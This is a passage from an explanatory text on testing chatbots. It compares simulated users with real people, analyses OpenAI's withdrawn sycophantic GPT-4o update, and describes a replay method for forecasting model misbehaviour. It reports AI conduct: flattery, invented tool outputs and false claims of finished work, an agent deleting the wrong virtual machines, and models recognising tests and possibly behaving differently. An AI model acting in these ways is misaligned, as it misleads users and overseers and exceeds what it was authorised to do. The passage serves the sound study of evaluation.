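A simulator can behave realistically and still rate conversations differently from people. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants to rate each conversation and had GPT-5.1 rate the same ones. GPT-5.1's ratings of whether the agent seemed human-like, on a scale of "no", "partially" and "yes", averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, so developers can't correct its ratings simply by lowering them all.

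The results from the program that checks the database often differed from people's judgments too. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those the program passed.

The participants could have been wrong, since a customer may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong order. But the program can also reject an acceptable solution, and it gives the same mark to a completed request and a correct refusal. *Measurement Without Validity* by Caban (2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Doing nothing leaves the database unchanged, which would be the correct final state whenever the agent should refuse a request.

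Adding more automated judges wouldn't make simulated conversations more realistic. Caban points out that judges can agree perfectly about a distorted simulation. If ten models all rate the three-turn air-purifier conversation as smooth, they may be right, but people would still need eight turns.

### Results that depend on who plays the customer

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. So if one company's agent scores 73% and a rival's scores 68% with a different simulator, the difference is weak evidence that the first agent is better.

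The size of the difference is uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs, which typically varied by three or four points. Sonnet 4.5's training data may also have included the benchmark's tasks, which would give the customer it simulates more information than customers usually have.

The researchers measured the difficulty of each task by running it five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then selected 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

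The simulated average was therefore 50%, and the average with American participants was 45.2%. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

To prevent this cancellation, Seshadri and colleagues calculate

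calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants, the error was 15.1 points.

Some of that error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row and being put in the 0% group. When people then succeed at it 20% of the time, the simulated result seems too low. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting each task's difficulty from the average across all their simulators. They also found a calibration error of 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, so on this measure it was nearly as close to people as they were to each other, though its style was very different. GPT-5.1's error was 17.2 points.

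In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

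Simulated customers also gave a misleading picture of what needed fixing. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% with people. Human customers alone caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of their instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might overlook other improvements, such as having the agent repeat an order back to the customer before changing it.

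### Making simulated users more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user more realistic by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, its overall realism score instead fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages dropped from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

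Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and location reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and location increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

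*RealUserSim* builds 7,275 user profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations with chatbots. It reports that simulators without such profiles matched real users' style only 6% to 8% of the time, and that handwritten instructions often made models exaggerate the traits they described. Real conversations show habits that a developer might not think to write down. But the people in them had already chosen to use a chatbot, so they may not represent patients or shoppers who haven't.

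### Correcting the score with a small human sample

Developers can also leave the simulator as it is and correct its results by having people repeat some of the simulated tasks. Robot engineers similarly correct simulation results by repeating some tests on a real robot.

Such a correction applies to the mix of people in the sample. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulated average was 4.8 points too high for American participants as a whole. Subtracting 4.8 points would correct that average, but the result would still be 5.8 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. It would also be 5.4 points too low for speakers of Standard American English, for whom the uncorrected figure was almost exactly right. The developer needs enough people from each group to make separate corrections.

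Small samples are more useful for detecting large errors than for choosing between similar agents. With 100 human conversations and a 60% success rate, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, which is small enough to show that a simulated score of 85% is badly wrong. But a developer would need more than 1,000 human conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 63% and 57%.

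The correction can also stop working when the chatbot changes. Suppose a medical chatbot scores 61% with simulated patients and 34% with people, a difference of 27 points. Its developers then train it to ask more questions. Its score with simulated patients rises only to 65%, because they had already volunteered most of their symptoms. Its score with people rises to 50%, because it now asks about symptoms they used to leave out. Subtracting the old 27-point difference from 65% would predict a score of 38% with people and miss most of the improvement.

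Changing the test conditions may change who the simulated users are. *The Illusion of Intervention* calls this *user drift*. For example, a model might simulate a more patient customer when the wait is long than when it is short. The test would then underestimate how much customers dislike waiting. In a randomised trial with people, the long-wait and short-wait groups are similar before the wait begins, so this problem doesn't arise.

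Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard cases. Developers should check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators, and should keep the conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to test it. As Blackburn (2025) reports in *Bot-ched advice*, the Oxford team warned against relying on "the tech-literate pals of software developers" as testers. Such people are likely to know what a chatbot needs to be told.

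## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Since simulated users are unrealistic, a developer might test a new version of a chatbot on some of its real users instead. OpenAI did this with a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The people in the trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

### Tay

An older case shows how strongly the public can shape a chatbot's behaviour. In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter with the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* adds that Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. Within hours, Tay was repeating what users said and then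 producing racially charged posts of its own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users.

People wrote Tay's worst inputs because Tay was there to answer them, whereas fog would have reached the county's road with or without a deer sign. No collection of ordinary conversations from before the launch, however large, would have contained those inputs, though testers playing hostile users might have come up with something similar.

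ChatGPT's users also influence how it behaves, but more slowly. OpenAI uses their ratings in training and tests each new version before release.

### What OpenAI changed and checked

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The last stage of the model's training was reinforcement learning, as with the CoinRun agents, but several *reward signals* scored its responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

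OpenAI then ran its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

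None of the release tests measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of honesty.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on a New York Times investigation with more than 40 interviews, describes how OpenAI tested the update. Engineers had made many versions and tried a handful on users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

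The two accounts differ on how clearly experts identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review, but the second account suggests that OpenAI knew more about the problem.

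OpenAI released the update because the user trial was positive. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the user trial over the experts. This was harder to see at the time, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, too few to establish how often a tester's vague unease pointed to a real problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about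 24 hours later. Free users got the restored version first, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

### OpenAI's explanation

In a short account published on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it proposed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

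An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model can answer the café owner honestly or with flattery, and the old rewards favour the honest answer by 0.30 points. Adding user ratings moves the balance 0.25 points towards flattery, and a second change moves it 0.10:

| Training | Advantage of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| Old rewards | 0.30 |
| With user ratings only | 0.05 |
| With the second change only | 0.20 |
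| With both | −0.05 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that honesty still won. With both, training favours flattery.

This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. Engineers could test it by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but neither account reports such an experiment. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but this finding comes from inside the company too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

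Researchers at Meta have tested part of the idea on a different chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when users would react to a message with a heart, which they did about once in 1,000 messages. They used its predictions as an additional reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried three versions on real users:

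| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies also became more cheerful. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. HH, by contrast, tended to keep conversations going. The side effects of rewarding users' reactions may therefore depend heavily on which reaction the developer chooses.

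Han and colleagues' experiment supports the general claim that a reward based on users' reactions can make a chatbot more pleasant and less helpful. But it didn't measure sycophancy, and it changed only one reward, so it provides little evidence about how OpenAI's changes combined.

The users in OpenAI's trial may also have liked something about HH other than its flattery, since it differed from its predecessor in many ways. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report an experiment with 1,500 participants, who rated a chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic. They suggest that ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as people want.

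### Coverage of situations and of behaviours

OpenAI's trial avoided the main weakness of simulated users, because real people were having their own conversations. A more general version of the formula for a test score shows what was still missing:

score = Σ P(x) · m(x, f(x))

Here x is a situation, P(x) is how often it occurs, f(x) is the chatbot's response and m is what the developer measures about that response, such as whether it gets a thumbs-up. *Coverage of situations* depends on how well P matches deployment. *Coverage of behaviours* depends on whether some m detects each kind of behaviour that matters. The county's summer photographs had the wrong P. OpenAI's trial had a realistic P, at least for short-term use, but no m that detected flattery.

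A larger trial would have made the mistake more convincing. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of the old version's responses and 6% of the flattering version's. With 1,000 responses from each, the difference is about one standard error and could easily be chance. With 100,000 from each, it is nearly ten standard errors, and the case for releasing the flattering version looks overwhelming.

A live trial can catch a bad model if the fault affects what the trial measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chatbots for social conversation. Version 12 did unusually well on a model that predicted users' preferences, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor. But in a seven-day trial, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The developers found that they had fitted the chatbot too closely to the prediction model.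 The trial exposed this fault because people used the chatbot less, whereas HH's fault may have made people use ChatGPT more.

OpenAI could have measured flattery by having people reread the trial's conversations and mark excessive praise. It didn't need new data, unlike the county, which had to photograph fog. But someone would first have had to think of looking for flattery. Expert testers are useful because they can object to something nobody planned to measure.

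### Staged release and rollback

A *staged release* exposes a new version to the world gradually, so that developers can stop before a fault reaches everyone. It can have four stages:

1. In a *shadow run*, the new version receives copies of real messages and writes replies that users never see.
2. In a small trial, often called an *A/B test*, a random group of users gets the new version, and developers compare them with users of the old one.
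3. The developers extend the new version to more users while watching for problems.
4. If they find a serious one, they restore the previous version, which is called a *rollback*.

Google's silent trial of its mammogram system was a shadow run. A shadow run of a chatbot has the same limit, because users don't see the new version's replies and so can't react to them. A shadow run of HH would have revealed its flattery only if someone had read the replies or tested them for it.

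The small trial provides real reactions and limits the harm. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a trial on 1% of them would have involved 5 million. (The 1% is invented, because OpenAI hasn't said how small its trial was.)

Such a trial can be large enough to reveal rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 5 million would include 3,500 such people. If a new version increased that number by 10%, its group would include 350 more of them than an equally large group using the old version. That is about four times the difference of 86 that chance would typically produce. But in the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so even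 a much larger trial would have missed the increase.

OpenAI decided to withdraw the update after monitoring early use and feedback, and then rolled it back quickly. All users had the previous version again about five days after the rollout began. The fault was unusually easy to notice because people could post ChatGPT's absurd compliments online.

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, had a milder form of the same fault, which had gone unnoticed. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI described its responses as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If a new version flattered people as much as GG did, an A/B test between the two would make the new version look acceptable.

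Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only a few days, so withdrawing it could have prevented at most a few of these cases. There is also no comparison group, so it's impossible to tell from these cases how many of the crises sycophancy caused.

### Tests for sycophancy after the rollback

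OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trial looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the lack of one at OpenAI surprised some experts. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown.

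The first detailed figures on sycophancy came with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of messages, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The fixed test therefore predicted the improvement fairly well. However, these are OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't include how common sycophantic responses were to begin with.

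OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This directly trains the model to flatter less, but it can make the score less reliable as a test. A model might learn to avoid the phrases that the scoring system detects and still agree with whatever the user believes. People or a separate scoring system would have to check the result.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an update made that October with more than 170 mental health experts, and new tests for emotional reliance. The company said that responses falling short of its aims had become 65% to 80% less common.

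Many users disliked the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes users' complaints that GPT-5 was "neutered" and had forgotten its rapport with them. OpenAI later let people choose a friendlier personality, and in October 2025 its head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so the company was still trying to increase a measure much like the one that had favoured HH.

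Evidence from 2026 suggests that sycophancy remains common. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. They also sent 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, which were about as sycophantic on average, and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Talking to the chatbot in the main experiment still moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings on average, probably because it also gave them useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect.

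That comparison of models covers only first replies, and *FIGS* (2026) suggests that most sycophancy appears later in a conversation. It tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in simulated conversations. Of the sycophantic failures it cited, 94% came after the first reply, where a test of single messages would have missed them.

*FIGS* also included 110 scenarios in which the user deserved some validation. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but they failed more often in these scenarios, and about half of the new failures were severe. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model under ordinary instructions, but a test of sycophancy alone would have missed that it was also the worst at giving validation when it was due, failing 26.4% of the time.

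## Replaying real conversations to predict how a new model will behave

A shadow run tests a new chatbot on copies of messages as people send them. A developer can also test it on conversations that have already ended, which leaves time to study the replies before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this method, which it calls *deployment simulation*, as a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use and to check the forecast afterwards. The method needs no simulated users, because a real person wrote every message that the model answers.

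### How the replay works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how its successor, GPT-5.4, will behave. The replay has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
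4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates.

Using old conversations means nobody has to invent the situations, but someone still has to decide what to measure. None of the 20 faults OpenAI tracked is flattery, although encouraging users to depend on the chatbot and reinforcing their delusions come close. A replay would probably have caught the flattering GPT-4o update only if the search in step 3 had found the flattery.

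### The test on four releases

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tested the method on the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing information that could identify people.

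The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' software. Their forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how the models behave when, for example, someone uploads a contract.

Eleven of the 20 faults are kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow or wants to limit, such as harassment. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 graded all the replies, both replayed and real.

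### Twelve out of thirteen

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a test OpenAI already used in its safety reports, made up of difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine of the 20 faults, so the three changes of model gave 27 comparisons.

In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Both were wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2.

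Three of those five concern extremism. None of the models gave an extremist answer to the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The replay has an advantage here because it can measure a fault even if the existing prompts no longer provoke it. Without extremism, though, the replay scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

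On the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the replay's success rate as 92% (12 out of 13) in a passage about all 20 categories, but that figure covers only nine of them. Across all 20 categories, the replay's success rate for large changes was 84%.

Before a release, a developer can see which rates the replay predicts will change a lot, but not which ones actually will. So for deciding whether to release a model, it is more useful to know how often the replay gets the direction right when it predicts a large change, and its record there is still good. In the rates Williams and colleagues published, the replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

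### The forecast that nothing will change

OpenAI also used the replay to predict the rates themselves. Over 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, it reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some faults are over 100 times more common than others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. The obvious comparison is a forecast that the new model will have exactly the same rates as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and both have a median error of about 1.5.

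Williams and colleagues had planned a stricter comparison in advance. It penalises each forecast according to how surprising it makes the observed number of faults. If p is the predicted rate and q the real one, the extra penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

q · ln(q/p) − q + p

This is zero when p equals q. Five of the faults show how it works, with rates and penalties per 100,000 replies:

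| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Penalty for the replay | Penalty for "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.2 | 97 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 3 | 9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 14 | 0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 73 | 17 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 105 | 5 |

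The replay's best result was correctly predicting that false statements about tools would triple. It did badly on fabricated facts, predicting that they would halve. Compared with assuming no change, the replay had a lower penalty on 11 of the 20 faults but a slightly higher average penalty.

To test whether the replay was better overall, Williams and colleagues flipped the signs of the 20 differences in every possible way, about a million combinations. If neither method is better, the real combination should be typical of these. In 66% of them, the average was at least as favourable to the replay as the real average (p = 0.66), so the test gives no reason to prefer the replay.

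The replay was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. But this split favors the replay, because it selects the cases where assuming no change is sure to be wrong.

### A pipeline change after the release

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly before seeing the outcomes, which is unusual for a company testing its own product. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then made the replay more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Afterwards, they found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the replay look worse.

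| Forecasts | Better than "no change" | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 faults (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The outcomes can't have influenced the April forecasts, but anyone deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set of forecasts, which wasn't significantly better than either alternative. Williams and colleagues also say the final result against the difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, even though p is below 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

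### A fault forecast at 1.7 that occurred at 35.2

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the fault had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when it had become three times as common.

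The same fault is the main evidence that step 3 can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that release. But they ran the search in hindsight, for one fairly common fault.

An error of this kind can have two causes. The replay may differ from the real service, for example because its browser works differently. Or people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's *own* conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes the difference in conversations:

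forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

The factor in the first bracket measures the effect of changed conversations, and the other measures the fidelity of the replay. If the replay's environment halves the rate of a fault and the older conversations double it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

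With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the kind that runs ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. More conversations would not have reduced this error, just as more trials do not make an inaccurate robot simulator accurate.

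A developer can remove part of such an error by comparing one replay with another. The replays put the harassment rate at 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which predicts almost no change. The real rate rose slightly, from 56.0 to 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have wrongly predicted a fall of a third. Comparing the two replays works better because both underestimated harassment, so the errors mostly cancel.

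Changes in the conversations had only a small effect, which is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. A model with a major new ability might attract quite different requests. Even for a single model, rates often varied more from week to week than between successive releases. Williams and colleagues therefore think using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

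### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may use them hundreds of times in one task, to read files, run programs or contact other computers. By the time of the replay, the files have changed. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests of its models had reached real organisations.

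Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the tools. The agent issues a command, and the second model writes what the command would have returned. They gave this simulator four aids:

- *The original session.* If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, it can get the same answer, including any temporary failure.
- *The code as it was at the time*, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands that don't need a network.
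- *A database of past commands and their results*, which shows what a tool's output normally looks like.
- *Read-only access to online services*, so that it can look things up without changing them.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replaced it in the replay. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated endings of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

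If the judge recognises the real session in a share d of cases and guesses in the rest, it picks the simulation (1 − d)/2 of the time, so d fell from 77% to 1%. This is a large improvement, but it measures only what one judge could detect. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the simulations may be hard for this judge in particular to detect. When OpenAI used a similar simulator for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, with that newer model as the judge, it picked the simulation 42% of the time, which corresponds to a d of 16%.

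A better check is whether the model misbehaves as often with simulated tools as with real ones. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". But in that case the simulator could often copy the answers from the original session. It has less to copy when a new model takes a different approach, and new faults may appear in those cases.

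The replays of coding sessions have since given one useful warning, that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, but it couldn't find them and deleted three others instead. The match is weaker evidence than a forecast from older sessions alone would be, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

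### Tests that a model can recognise

Replayed conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and for any thoughts about how its work would be checked.

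| Source | Labelled a test by GPT-5.2 | Reasoning mentions such a test | Reasoning considers how work is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming a score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a mathematics exam) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

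The 5.4% are mistakes, apparently often in conversations about students' homework or with people trying out the chatbot. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests slightly less often than real ones, and it labelled nearly all conventional tests correctly. Explicit mentions were also rarer in the replays, at about 21 in 300,000 replies compared with 54 in real use. That gap is too large to be chance, so even here the replay wasn't an exact copy of real use.

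GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations in this experiment, so the results don't show whether conversations look less natural when a new model continues from an older model's replies, as it must in a forecast.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so the share of tests it recognises doesn't show whether its test results are accurate. Suppose two models recognise every test and misbehave in 2% of real tasks. The first also misbehaves in 2% of tests, so its test result is accurate, but the second never misbehaves in tests, so its result is badly wrong.

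The table also mixes up labelling a task as a test when asked with mentioning it while working, and a model can do one without the other. The model that labelled SWE-Bench tasks as tests did so in answer to a direct question after the work had finished. None of the roughly 3,000 pieces of reasoning written during the work mentioned being tested for good behaviour. The tests for hidden misbehaviour combine 15 sets of tasks, and the model labelled at least 99.7% of each set as tests. But in eight of the sets its reasoning never mentioned being tested, and a single set accounts for nearly all of the 26.8%.

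To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a researcher would have to give it the same task with and without the signs of a test, as in the contrastive tests of image classifiers. Williams and colleagues instead used a model to estimate, from the tested model's written reasoning, how much thoughts about being tested had influenced each decision. The estimates were far higher for the tests of misbehaviour than for real conversations, but they are reliable only if the written reasoning reflects why the model acted as it did.

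*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of their behaviour. Comparing the replay method's forecasts with real rates after release can partly check for this problem. If the replayed and real rates match, awareness of being tested can't be distorting the result much, at least for faults that the graders can detect.

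### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Nobody outside OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had agreed to publish them in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had newer OpenAI models write the final reply in each of about 100,000 conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private records.

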